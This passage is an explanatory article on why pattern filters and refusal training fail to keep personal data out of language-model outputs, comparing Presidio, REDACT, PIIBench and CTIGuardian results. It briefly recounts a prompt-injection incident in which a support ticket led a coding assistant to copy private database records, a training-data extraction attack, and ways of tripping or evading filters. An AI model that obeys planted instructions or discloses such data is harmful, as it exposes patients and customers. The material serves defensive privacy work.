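# Why pattern filters and refusal training fail to protect personal data in language model outputs, and how fine-tuning weakens them

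## Personal data in model outputs and the two layers meant to catch it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it by or about real people, and organisations then use them on letters, case files and medical records. Their output sometimes includes details about real people, such as a home address, a date of birth or an illness.

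Developers commonly use two layers of protection to keep personal data from reaching the wrong reader. A pattern filter searches the model's output for text in a known format, such as a phone number, and masks it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. How much either layer can protect depends on what counts as personal data and how the data got into the output.

### What counts as personal data

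The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data broadly in its opening chapter, *CHAPTER I General provisions*, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone is identifiable if others could single them out, directly or indirectly, by a name or number or by facts about their body, finances or social life. Personal data is therefore information that identifies a person, alone or combined with other information, or that concerns a person already identified. For example, "has diabetes" identifies nobody by itself, but it becomes personal data when it is attached to a name.

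Many research papers use the American term personally identifiable information (PII), which is usually narrower than "personal data". Definitions vary even within the US government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three in its glossary entry for *PII*. One covers only information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or combined with other information, while another adds medical, financial and employment information linked to the person.

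A direct identifier singles a person out by itself, while an indirect identifier does so only together with other facts. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, give a passport number as an example of the first and a date of birth as an example of the second. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that gender, birth date and postal code together identify 87% of people in the United States. Legal lists of direct identifiers are looser than this definition. The US rule on health records, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, counts names and telephone numbers as direct identifiers, although many people share a name.

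Organisations also hold sensitive fields, which are kinds of value they must keep confidential whether or not they identify anyone. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that pool their reports of cyberattacks to train a shared model. The reports contain internal IP addresses (the numbers of machines on a company's own network), open ports and unpatched software versions. These details need not reveal anything about a person, but all of them would help an attacker.

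A leak is an output that discloses personal data or a sensitive field to someone who should not receive it. The recipient is part of the definition. A message that tells a patient her own test result is the service working as intended, and the same message sent to her employer is a leak. (Researchers use the term contextual privacy for a model's ability to judge whether sharing a piece of information suits the people, purpose and setting.)

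### How a model learns, and what it may keep

Pre-training comes first and takes by far the most text. The developer feeds the model a passage, has it guess each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the right token becomes a little more likely. In symbols, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \log M(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

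where $M$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that did come next. Nothing in this formula separates a rule of grammar from a phone number. The model can lower its loss by learning either.

Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task or domain. In the common supervised form, each example pairs an instruction $i$ with a desired response $r$, and training reduces $-\log f_\theta(r \mid c, i)$, where $c$ is any surrounding context, such as earlier messages, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A clinic might use a patient's message as the instruction and a nurse's reply as the response.

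Clinics have practical reasons to fine-tune models. *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* lists three faults of off-the-shelf models in medical settings: they lack detailed specialist knowledge, don't follow local treatment guidelines, and refuse requests because of built-in safety checks. So some customers already see refusals as a nuisance when they start fine-tuning.

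The company that made the model usually does refusal training between these two stages. In the simplest form, developers collect requests the model should decline, pair them with refusals, and train the model until it is likely to refuse requests of that type.

### Four routes into an output

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts privacy incidents involving language models into five types. These include breaches of chats stored by the provider, which output safeguards can't prevent because the data doesn't leak through a model output. The incidents that do involve outputs follow four routes.

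**Memorised in pre-training.** A model memorises training text when it stores the text in its weights and can reproduce it. Mireshghallah and Li cite the firm Truffle Security, which found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page. Mireshghallah and Li nonetheless think researchers have overrated memorisation as a source of leaks, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times in the training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), however, reports that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses were particularly prone to leak from current models in its tests. Both could be right if the details that leak are mostly those repeated across many pages. In that case, people with a small online presence would be at less risk.

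**Memorised in fine-tuning.** Mireshghallah and Li are more concerned about memorisation during fine-tuning, because it makes more passes over less text. The text also tends to be private. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that medical datasets typically include sensitive patient records, which a model can repeat after deployment. Often nobody meant the model to learn such details. Furukawa and Oprea study medical and legal conversations in which people mention personal details in passing, while the developer only wanted the model to give better answers.

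**Present in the context.** A model can output personal data from anything the system gives it for a task, even if its weights don't contain that data. The source can be the user's prompt, retrieved documents, tool results, or notes stored from earlier chats. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a hospital in Brussels built into its record system. The software fetches structured patient data and clinical documents so that the model can answer physicians' questions about them.

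Problems arise when the data reaches people who shouldn't see it. In one incident that Mireshghallah and Li recount, an attacker planted instructions in a support ticket, and a coding assistant with access to the company's database copied private records back into the ticket. Data can also leak without an attacker, as when an assistant in voice mode reads private details aloud in public. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) sets up a test in which an observer tries to work out from the output whether a particular stored memory was in the model's context. An output can fail this test even if the memory only influenced it and is never stated.

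A model can also infer personal facts from clues, even when no document in front of it states them. Staab and colleagues showed that models can deduce attributes such as location, occupation and ethnicity from innocuous-looking text. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) cites that work as a reason why removing names no longer guarantees privacy. Models can also infer location from photographs. In April 2025, people began uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place correctly.

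Researchers have studied these routes very unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% were about leakage of training data (which includes both kinds of memorisation), 5.8% were about inference, and 2.0% were about leakage from the context.

### Where each layer sits

The model receives the user's message, along with anything the system has retrieved, and its weights turn that input into text. The pattern filter then searches the text, masks what matches its rules, and passes the rest to the reader.

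The filter therefore sits outside the model and checks finished text. Its rules are mostly regular expressions, which describe the shape of a string, such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". Some filters add word lists or checksums, which are arithmetic tests that a genuine card number passes and most random digits fail. These rules treat a phone number the same way whether it came from pre-training, came from a patient's file or was made up. Commercial and open-source products often mix methods. Microsoft's Presidio, for instance, combines regular expressions with a learned detector, a trained model that uses the surrounding words to identify personal data (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026, *REDACT*).

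Refusal training changes the model's weights rather than adding a separate component, so it acts before there is any text for a filter to search. The same weights also hold the model's grammar and any phone numbers it has memorised. A clinic that fine-tunes the model leaves the filter unchanged but alters the weights that the refusals depend on.

### Recall, precision and F1

Three figures measure how well a filter or detector performs. Suppose a batch of messages contains 100 identifiers, and the detector raises 90 flags, of which 80 are correct.

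- Recall is the share of the items it should have caught that it did catch: 80 / 100 = 0.80. It missed 20.
- Precision is the share of its flags that were right: 80 / 90 ≈ 0.89. It masked 10 harmless pieces of text.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.80 × 0.89 / (0.80 + 0.89) ≈ 0.84.

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging every word. But F1 weights the two equally, even though a false flag only makes a letter harder to read, while a miss may reveal to a stranger who is ill. Even a recall of 0.80 can leave many messages partly exposed. If a message contains four identifiers and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it catches all four only 41% of the time.

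The main scoring rule that Vats and colleagues use counts a flag as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the true item at all, so a detector gets full credit for masking half of a name. They also report a stricter score that requires an exact match. Because an average can hide very low recall in one category, they calculate recall separately for three tiers of sensitivity. The top tier covers health data and similar matters, as well as dates of birth, which are especially useful for linking records. The middle tier covers most direct identifiers, and the bottom tier covers indirect identifiers such as a person's city. Precision can't be calculated by tier because a false flag corresponds to no real item and so belongs to no tier.

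### A clinic's assistant

A hypothetical clinic fine-tunes a model on several years of patient messages and staff replies, then uses it to draft answers to new messages. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) did much the same at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, they fine-tuned a model on 499,286 message-and-reply pairs, after using software to replace names and phone numbers with tags. The hypothetical clinic skips that step.

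One day a man writes to ask whether his blood test can wait, and the assistant drafts this:

> Yes, March is fine. Ruth Adeyemi (555-0142, patient no. KR-40718) also put hers off, and her antiretrovirals have kept the virus undetectable.

Adeyemi is another patient. The draft gives her name, phone number and clinic patient number, along with a remark that reveals she has HIV without naming the disease. The patient number means nothing to most outsiders, but it is still personal data. According to *Recital 26 UK GDPR*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the regulation's preamble, pseudonymised data still concerns an identifiable person if additional information could link it to them. The patient number is also a sensitive field, because the clinic must withhold such numbers.

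Nobody could tell from the draft alone how the details got there. The model may have memorised Adeyemi's old messages during fine-tuning, or the system may have retrieved the wrong file.

A member of staff might catch the mistake. In the live pilots that *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. Mireshghallah and Li, however, cite studies in which people overseeing AI systems largely failed to notice privacy harms, so the clinic has reason to want the two automatic layers to work. This is what it would expect of them:

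| Item in the draft | What it is | Pattern filter | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adeyemi | Direct identifier | Stops it if the name is on a word list | Stops it |
| 555-0142 | Direct identifier | Stops it by its format | Stops it |
| KR-40718 | Direct identifier and sensitive field | Stops it if the clinic has written a rule for its format | Stops it |
| The remark about antiretrovirals | Health data about an identified person | Lets it through | Stops it |

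The last column has the same entry in every row because refusal training depends on the kind of information rather than its format. A model that has learned to withhold other people's private details should withhold all four. Refusal training is the only one of the two layers expected to help with the remark about antiretrovirals.

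## What pattern matching recognises and what it misses

Pattern filters work well on values that an authority issues in a fixed format, such as card numbers, but poorly on names and most of the facts people would least want a stranger to read. Their performance is hard to quantify because published recall for the same kinds of value ranges from 0% to 100%.

### Building a rule

A US Social Security number has nine digits, usually in the layout 123-45-6789. In a regular expression, `[0-9]` stands for any one digit and `{3}` means "three of those", so a first attempt is:

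`[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{4}`

This also matches the middle of a longer string, such as the part number 5123-45-67890. Putting `\b`, which marks the edge of a word or number, at both ends prevents that. Some people write the number with spaces or dots, so the hyphen becomes `[- .]`, meaning "a hyphen, a space or a dot":

`\b[0-9]{3}[- .][0-9]{2}[- .][0-9]{4}\b`

The rule still misses 123456789. The author could make the separators optional, but then every nine-digit number would match, including order numbers.

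Some filters run a second test on each match. The documentation page *Validators* describes one for Social Security numbers, which discards a match if the first three digits are 000, 666, or at least 900, if the middle two are 00, or if the last four are 0000. About 89% of all nine-digit strings (898 × 99 × 9,999) pass this test, so it removes few false matches.

### Adding a checksum

Card numbers allow a much stronger test, because the last digit depends on all the others. Cisco, the network equipment company, describes this test, called the Luhn algorithm. It doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and adds up all the individual digits, so that a doubled 5 counts as 1 + 0. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

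Take 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies reserve for testing:

- The eight digits that stay as they are (two 4s and six 5s) add up to 38.
- The other eight are also two 4s and six 5s. Each 4 becomes 8, which gives 16. Each 5 becomes 10, which counts as 1, and that gives 6.
- The total is 38 + 16 + 6 = 60, so the number passes.

Changing the final 4 to a 5 makes the total 61, which fails the checksum. Only one in ten random digit strings passes, so the checksum removes about 90% of accidental matches. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, the company's compliance product Purview uses this test on strings of 14 to 19 digits and ignores reserved test numbers like the one above.

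The checksum can make a filter miss personal data in a language model's output. Suppose a model has memorised a real 16-digit card number and reproduces it with one wrong digit. The altered number fails the Luhn test, so the filter lets it through. But only 16 valid numbers differ from the altered one by a single digit, one for each position, and the real number is among them.

### How Presidio combines rules with a language model

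The main studies of pattern filters all test Presidio, which has a learned detector as well as rules. According to the code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, a small language-processing model, by default one from the open-source library spaCy, first labels likely names of people and places. Presidio then runs all its recognisers, which each look for one or more kinds of item and give every match a confidence score. Next, it raises the scores of matches with supporting words nearby, such as "phone" in front of a number. Finally, it drops duplicates and any match that scores below a threshold the operator can set.

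Presidio's detection method depends on the type of data. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists "pattern match and checksum" for card numbers. Social Security numbers have no check digit, so Presidio relies on the pattern and nearby words. For people's names, the document lists "custom logic and context" with no pattern, and the spaCy model detects names by default. Presidio's overall scores therefore include names that regular expressions alone would have missed.

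Equalify, a University of Illinois Chicago project, switched off Presidio's learned detectors for names, dates and places because they had flagged technical terms, according to a comment in its code. Only the pattern-based detectors remain. Even with all detectors on, Presidio may not find all sensitive information, according to Microsoft's *Presidio* page, which advises users to add other protections. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), whose teams have used Presidio alongside language models at companies with strict data-sharing rules, also says that it "isn't foolproof".

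### Where patterns work

The best results for regular expressions come from Stantchev's *Hardening x402* (2026). x402 is a protocol that lets AI agents pay for web resources. Every payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, which go to the seller and to a company that settles the payment. Stantchev built a filter to remove personal data from these fields before the request is sent. He tested it on 2,000 artificial requests he generated, which contained 875 labelled items, and compared regular expressions alone with a mode that adds Presidio's language model.

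| Type of item | Number of items | Recall, patterns only | Recall, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 313 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| International bank account numbers (IBANs) | 96 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Social Security numbers | 85 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Card numbers | 28 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Phone numbers | 32 | 0.781 | 0.969 |
| People's names | 321 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| All items | 875 | 0.625 | 0.834 |

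Excluding names, the patterns caught 547 of 554 items with no false flags. The seven misses were phone numbers, and Stantchev traces them mainly to one layout, +14155550182, which has none of the separators the rule was written to match. The patterns took at most 0.02 milliseconds for 99% of requests, compared with 5.73 milliseconds for the language model. For a clinic worried about card numbers in outgoing messages, a regular expression is an effective safeguard that adds little delay.

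The conditions favoured the filter, though. Stantchev drew the values from a small pool and inserted them in a few known layouts. All the text was in English, and nobody was trying to get past the filter. He notes that the filter does not handle data that a hostile server has encoded, split into pieces or altered with lookalike characters.

### Why names have no pattern

The recall of 0.000 on names comes from a limit of regular expressions, not from a badly written rule. A regular expression can only describe the characters in a string, and names have no characters or layout in common that other words lack. A rule for two capitalised words in a row matches Ruth Adeyemi, but it also matches New York and Blood Pressure, and it misses "ruth", "R. Adeyemi" and any name in a script without capital letters. Parents can also invent names, and some names, such as Grace, Mark and May, are ordinary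 words. Unlike names, Social Security numbers are recognisable because a government office issues them in a set format.

Detecting a name therefore takes either a list of names or evidence from the surrounding words. The language model in Stantchev's second mode uses the surrounding words, which explains why it reached only 0.551. In "Medical records for John Smith", the grammar and the capitals both point to a person. The web address `/records/john-smith/summary` has no sentence structure or capitals, so the model finds nothing. Stantchev used eleven forms of name, and the model reliably detected only about five, all full names in running text. It usually missed lower-case versions from web addresses, initials, surname-first forms and first names alone.

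An assistant's replies are mostly running text, so 0.551 is probably too low an estimate for them. The name "Ruth Adeyemi" appears in an ordinary sentence in the clinic's draft, so Presidio would have a fair chance of catching it, but a filter made only of regular expressions would have no chance.

### A test across 51 types and 25 languages

Stantchev tested six types of item in one language. REDACT, a benchmark that Vats and colleagues released in June 2026, covers 51 types and 25 languages in nine scripts. A language model wrote all 13,427 records, following a plan for each that fixed nine properties, including language, subject, format and how close together the personal details were. Running large models on the whole set would have been expensive, so the researchers tested five detectors on 1,000 records, 40 in each language.

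Besides Presidio, the tests included GLiNER, a small model that looks for the types of item the user names, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a learned detector. The other two were the general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were prompted to list the personal data in each record.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match | F1, average of 51 types | Recall, most sensitive tier |
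|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.77 |

Presidio came last on every measure. The fourth column weights each type equally, regardless of how often it occurs, and Presidio's 0.063 there means it found almost no instances of most types. Its recall was 0.23 on the least sensitive tier and 0.07 on the most sensitive, whereas the other four detectors all had their highest recall on the most sensitive tier.

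Much of the difference arises because that tier includes illnesses, allergies, religion, sexual orientation, union membership and criminal offences, none of which has a fixed format. No regular expression can cover all the ways of saying that someone is being treated for depression, for example. Microsoft's list of recognisers has an entry for nationality, religious and political groups, and a general one for dates, but nothing for illnesses or criminal records. The list also has national identifiers for eleven countries but none for Japan, Hungary or Denmark, whose languages are all in the test. Those gaps would be easier to fill, since someone could write the missing rules in an afternoon.

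Vats and colleagues also sorted items by how much of each the text shows. Presidio's recall was 0.23 on complete items such as "John Smith", 0.02 on partial ones such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number, and 0.07 on obfuscated ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.78 and 0.84 on partial items. Missing partial items matters for privacy because "J. Smith" plus a street name may be enough to find someone. The low recall on obfuscated items matters less, because they include placeholders such as "[NAME]", which reveal no personal data, as well as text garbled by scanning, which a person can often still read.

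REDACT's way of counting names probably also lowers every detector's score. Its answer key lists each full name three times, as the whole name, the given name and the surname. A tool with a single label for people's names may get credit for only one of these, even though masking the full name hides all three. Vats and colleagues do report weak scores on the parts of names for all five detectors.

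Two further weaknesses affect the tier results. The text is artificial, and Vats and colleagues haven't yet measured whether detectors rank the same way on real documents. They suspect that generated text states a religion or an illness more plainly than people do, which would flatter the large models. The tiers themselves are also uncertain. Two annotators checked 510 items and agreed about the tier 90.5% of the time, which sounds high, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

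$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0.25 with $p_o = 0.905$ implies that $p_e$ was about 0.87, so the annotators did only slightly better than chance. Small differences between tiers therefore mean little. Presidio's 0.07 against 0.74 and 0.77 for the large models is a far bigger gap than disputes over a tenth of the labels are likely to produce.

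### Why one benchmark found no card numbers

In *PIIBench*, Jha (2026) reports results that seem to contradict Stantchev's. Jha merged ten public datasets into one benchmark with 48 types of item and ran eight off-the-shelf systems on 1,398 records. Presidio scored highest, with an F1 of only 0.1385. It got none of the 23 credit card items or 13 IBANs right, and its F1 on 16 Social Security numbers was 0.02. In Stantchev's test, the mode that used Presidio caught every item of all three types.

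The two papers differ in several ways that could produce this result:

- **Scoring.** Jha gave credit only if a flag had the right type and exactly the right start and end. Stantchev gave credit for any overlap.
- **Labels.** Jha's credit card label also covers security codes and the names of card issuers. No card recogniser should flag "Visa" or a three-digit code, so some of the 23 items may not be card numbers at all.
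- **Translation between labels.** Jha used a hand-made table to convert each system's labels into the benchmark's own. He describes IBANs and IP addresses as types that Presidio doesn't cover, but Microsoft lists recognisers for both. Correct flags may have been lost in the conversion.
- **Checksums.** Presidio ignores card numbers that fail the Luhn test. Jha doesn't report whether the numbers in his datasets pass it. If their makers typed in random digits, about nine in ten would fail.

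Another of Jha's results suggests that the scoring and labels kept many of the systems' correct answers from being counted. Piiranha, a detector built for personal data, was trained on one of the benchmark's ten datasets. That dataset supplies almost a quarter of the records, yet Piiranha's F1 over the whole test was 0.046. Jha attributes this to the other nine datasets being too different, but that can't easily explain why the records from Piiranha's own training dataset raised its score so little.

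The overall F1 also includes many items that have nothing to do with privacy. Of the 3,383 items in the test, 873 are terms from company accounts, such as "Revenue". Presidio was right to leave these terms alone, but doing so lowered its recall.

For these reasons, the zero on card numbers is weak evidence that Presidio can't recognise them, and Stantchev's result is the better guide to cleanly written values. PIIBench is more useful for comparing Presidio with the spaCy model inside it, because both were scored the same way. Their F1 scores on people's names and places differ by less than 0.001. On email addresses, Presidio scored 0.128 and spaCy scored zero. Presidio's patterns made almost no difference to name detection but provided all the email detection, which matches what Stantchev found.

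### How small miss rates add up

If a filter with recall $r$ catches or misses each item independently, it catches all $n$ items in a text with probability $r^n$.

| Recall | 1 item | 4 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.834 (Stantchev's better mode) | 83% | 48% | 1% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 92% | 62% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% |

A recall of 0.98 would be excellent by the standards of these studies, but it would still leave at least one item exposed in 38% of texts with 24 items. REDACT's records contain 24 items on average, but the last column is a hard case because many of those records are far longer than an ordinary reply, and the count includes repeats and the separate parts of names. The clinic's draft, with four items, is more typical. The same recall would leave at least one item exposed in about 8% of such drafts. Reducing that to 1% would require a recall of 0.9975.

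These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume that misses are independent. Pattern filters tend to fail on whole formats. A rule that misses one phone number without separators misses every phone number in that layout, so the misses cluster in certain texts and leave more of the others clean. In the extreme case, a filter would catch either everything in a text or nothing, and the share of clean texts would equal the recall. With a recall of 0.98 and 24 items per text, the true share would then lie between 62% and 98%. But clustering also means that a text with one miss is likely to have several.

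### When a filter blocks too much

Names have no pattern, so a filter without a learned detector can only catch them with a word list. The list ChatGPT used in late 2024 shows how this can go wrong. In November, users discovered that the chatbot stopped with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, it ended the chat if the name appeared anywhere in the user's prompt, for any reason. Users soon found other names that did the same, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, complained in remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2024) that his name made ChatGPT "as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death".

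Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface could still get the names, which is consistent with a filter outside the model. The list probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed it. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

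An OpenAI spokesperson told The Guardian that the Mayer block happened because "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". According to Mind Matters, the company told TechCrunch that this was an internal privacy tool. Many users guessed that someone called David Mayer had used his right under European law to have his data deleted. OpenAI declined to comment on that, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT down worldwide, in time for Apple Intelligence upgrade*. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI had lifted the block by December 3, but that several other names still triggered the error.

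A word list that blocks a name affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica notes that when ChatGPT blocked "David Mayer", a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used it to sort a class list. Outsiders could also use the block to interrupt other people's ChatGPT sessions. The engineer Riley Goodside hid the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have kept ChatGPT from processing a page by putting one of the blocked names on it.

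False positives aren't always this disruptive. Stantchev's language model wrongly flagged 21 strings as names, but the only effect was a placeholder in a payment request, and the payment still went through. He argues that such errors are worth accepting because nobody can take back a name once it has been disclosed.

The clinic would find that trade-off harder. To be sure of blocking "Ruth Adeyemi", it could put every patient's name on its word list, but the list would then contain thousands of names, including ordinary words like Grace and May. If one patient had the surname March, the filter would mask the date of the blood test in the draft, which begins "Yes, March is fine". The man who asked about the test is also a patient, so the filter would remove his name from the reply to him.

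## Domain-specific fields and detectors that learn from context

Some sensitive fields have a fixed format but share it with thousands of harmless values. A network port, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 65,535 that directs traffic to one program on a computer, but the number 8080 could also be a price or a head count. Similarly, the number 412 in a hospital might be a ward code that reveals a patient is on the cancer ward, or it might be a dose in milligrams.

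Only the surrounding words can distinguish these. Learned detectors use those words and catch much of what pattern filters miss, but they do badly when nothing nearby indicates what a value is.

### Why a rule for short numbers fails

A regular expression for one to five digits in a row matches every port number. Suppose a company's reports contain 10,000 numbers of that length, and 200 of them are ports. The rule flags all 10,000, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 200 / 10,000, or 2%. Masking everything it flags would also remove prices, years and quantities, leaving the reports useless. Excluding numbers above 65,535, the highest valid port, would hardly help, because most short numbers are below that limit.

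Precision depends on how rare the sensitive values are. If $p$ is the share of numbers that are ports, $r$ is the recall, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate (the share of the other numbers that the detector wrongly flags), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

For the broad rule, $p = 0.02$ and both $r$ and $f$ are 1, which gives a precision of 2% again. To reach 90% precision without missing a port, a detector could wrongly flag at most 22 of the 9,800 other numbers. A rule that looks only at digits can't do that, because port 443 and page 443 have the same digits.

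A rule can use some context by requiring the word "port" just before the number. It would then miss "listening on 443" and the last two numbers in "ports 80, 443 and 8080". The rule's author could add those phrasings, but people will keep writing new ones.

De-identification software can mistake numbers in maths lessons for personal data. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 transcripts that a US tutoring platform had masked with Presidio and its own rules. About 65% of the altered messages contained a mistaken mask. In one, the software mistook the answer to 9351 / 7 for a driver's licence number.

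The researchers filled the genuine gaps with invented details and tested several detectors on the result. Presidio flagged 3,386 false dates in transcripts that contained only a handful of real ones, and its overall precision was 0.254. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, when told which passages were about maths, flagged 16 false dates and had a precision of 0.888. Context removed most of the false alarms, but both systems still missed about a quarter of the personal data, with recall of 0.764 for Gemini and 0.747 for Presidio. A language model helped to write the answer key, which may have favoured Gemini.

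### CTIGuardian: a language model as the filter

CTIGuardian, which Batan Arachchige and colleagues released in December 2025, uses a prompted language model to protect fields like ports. To measure how much a fine-tuned model would leak without it, they first trained two copies of Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on reports about cyberattacks. They trained one copy on 5,093 records and the other on 12,945, each for 14 passes over the data.

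The attack assumes that the attacker has the training reports with the sensitive values removed. The attacker feeds the model the opening of a passage and lets it continue for up to 256 tokens. If the model has memorised the passage, the continuation may include the missing values. The leakage rate for a field is the share of its values in the training data that appear verbatim anywhere in the outputs.

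This table gives the rates before any defence and after CTIGuardian, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the language model inside it:

| Field | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 0% | 12.15% | 0% |
| Email addresses | 13.64% | 0% | 12.90% | 0% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 0% | 21.92% | 1.37% |
| Port numbers | 19.23% | 1.92% | 18.46% | 1.37% |
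| Software versions | 19.35% | 6.67% | 20.43% | 5.38% |

In CTIGuardian, a classifier reads the user's prompt and refuses it if it seems to seek sensitive values, even indirectly. For example, a prompt might stop halfway through an IP address so that the model completes it. If the prompt passes, the fine-tuned model answers, and a redactor rewrites the answer without the sensitive values. The classifier and redactor are the same general-purpose model, which gets its instructions from a few handwritten examples and needs no further training.

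Batan Arachchige and colleagues labelled 1,000 prompts from each dataset by hand to check the classifier, which made many mistakes. GPT-4o mini let through 10.4% of the harmful prompts from the first dataset and 4.3% from the second, and it wrongly refused 1.6% and 10.0% of the harmless ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, let through 20.1% and 16.8% and wrongly refused 3.6% and 22.5%. Leakage was also higher with Mistral, which removed all the IP and email addresses but missed 7.69% of the first model's ports and about a tenth of the software versions from each model.

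Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared CTIGuardian with Presidio, to which they added regular expressions for ports, software versions and common disguised forms of addresses. Presidio was reliable on addresses in standard formats but did poorly on ports and versions, and it leaked more than CTIGuardian in every field.

The comparison favours CTIGuardian, though, because it could both refuse prompts and clean answers, while Presidio could only clean answers. The researchers scored the two steps together, so some of CTIGuardian's advantage may come from refusing prompts rather than from recognising ports better.

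CTIGuardian also changes more of the text. The researchers compared each answer before and after redaction on three measures. Cosine similarity estimates how much of the meaning survives, BLEU counts shared short runs of words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both versions have in the same order. Each cell gives the first model's score and then the second's:

| Measure | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-7B | Presidio |
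|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 97.6% / 96.1% | 87.2% / 84.2% | 99.9% / 99.6% |
| BLEU | 81.9% / 71.9% | 74.6% / 64.2% | 98.0% / 98.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 91.4% / 88.3% | 81.5% / 79.6% | 98.2% / 98.2% |

A filter that did nothing would score 100% on all three, so Presidio leads partly because it left in data it should have removed. Batan Arachchige and colleagues also see an advantage in rewriting, because a placeholder such as "<IP_ADDRESS>" shows an attacker what kind of data was removed, while a fluent sentence hides the removal. That could be a drawback in a clinic, where a nurse who sees a placeholder can check the original but has no reason to question a fluent sentence that is missing a dose.

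The leakage figures have several limitations. They all come from one small, old model. The exact-match rule misses values with one wrong character and addresses that a filter only half masked. It may also count values the model never memorised, such as port 80, which a model could easily mention because it is the standard port for web traffic. The item counts also seem small. The first model's port rates of 19.23%, 1.92% and 7.69% match 10, 1 and 4 ports out of 52, so the gap between GPT-4o mini and Mistral there may be only three ports.

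The better version of CTIGuardian also sends every unredacted answer to OpenAI. This costs only 0.008 US cents and takes only 2.3 seconds per answer, but an organisation that wants to keep its ports secret may not want to share them with another company.

### How a learned detector labels text

A detector that runs on the organisation's own computers avoids that problem. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, one of the detectors in the REDACT test, works this way. OpenAI released it in April 2026 for anyone to download, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. According to OpenAI's model card (2026), it began as a language model that predicted the next token. OpenAI then replaced the part that outputs words with one that outputs labels, and let the model use the text on both sides of each token.

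Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of item: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of an item, or as a complete item by itself. One more label marks ordinary text, making 33 in total, and the model gives every token a probability for each label.

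Simply picking the likeliest label for each token can go wrong. Suppose "Ruth" and "Adeyemi" are one token each, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Beginning of a name | End of a name | Complete name | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adeyemi | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

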